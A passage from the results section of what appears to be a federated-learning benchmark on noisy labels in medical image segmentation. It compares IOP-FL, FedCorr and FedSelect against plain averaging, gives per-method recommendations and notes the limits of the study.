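| IOP-FL | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| FedCorr | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| FedSelect | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |

Replacing every clean label with a noisy one lowered plain averaging's score by less than five points, a much smaller drop than the simulated errors caused on CIFAR-10. Noise spread evenly over the clients did less harm than noise concentrated in some of them, although in the concentrated version the share of noisy images ranged from 29% to 74% depending on the collection. FedSelect beat plain averaging by about as much with clean labels as with noisy ones, so its advantage may have little to do with handling noise.

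Based on these results, the benchmark recommends FedSelect as the default and IOP-FL when every client has some noisy labels. For accurate outlines, it recommends plain averaging when every client has noise, whether in half or all of its labels. Its advice on confused classes is tentative because it rests mainly on the prostate images, where the experts often disagreed. Only some of the gains over plain averaging were statistically significant, and FedSelect needed so much computing power that it had to train on one image at a time.
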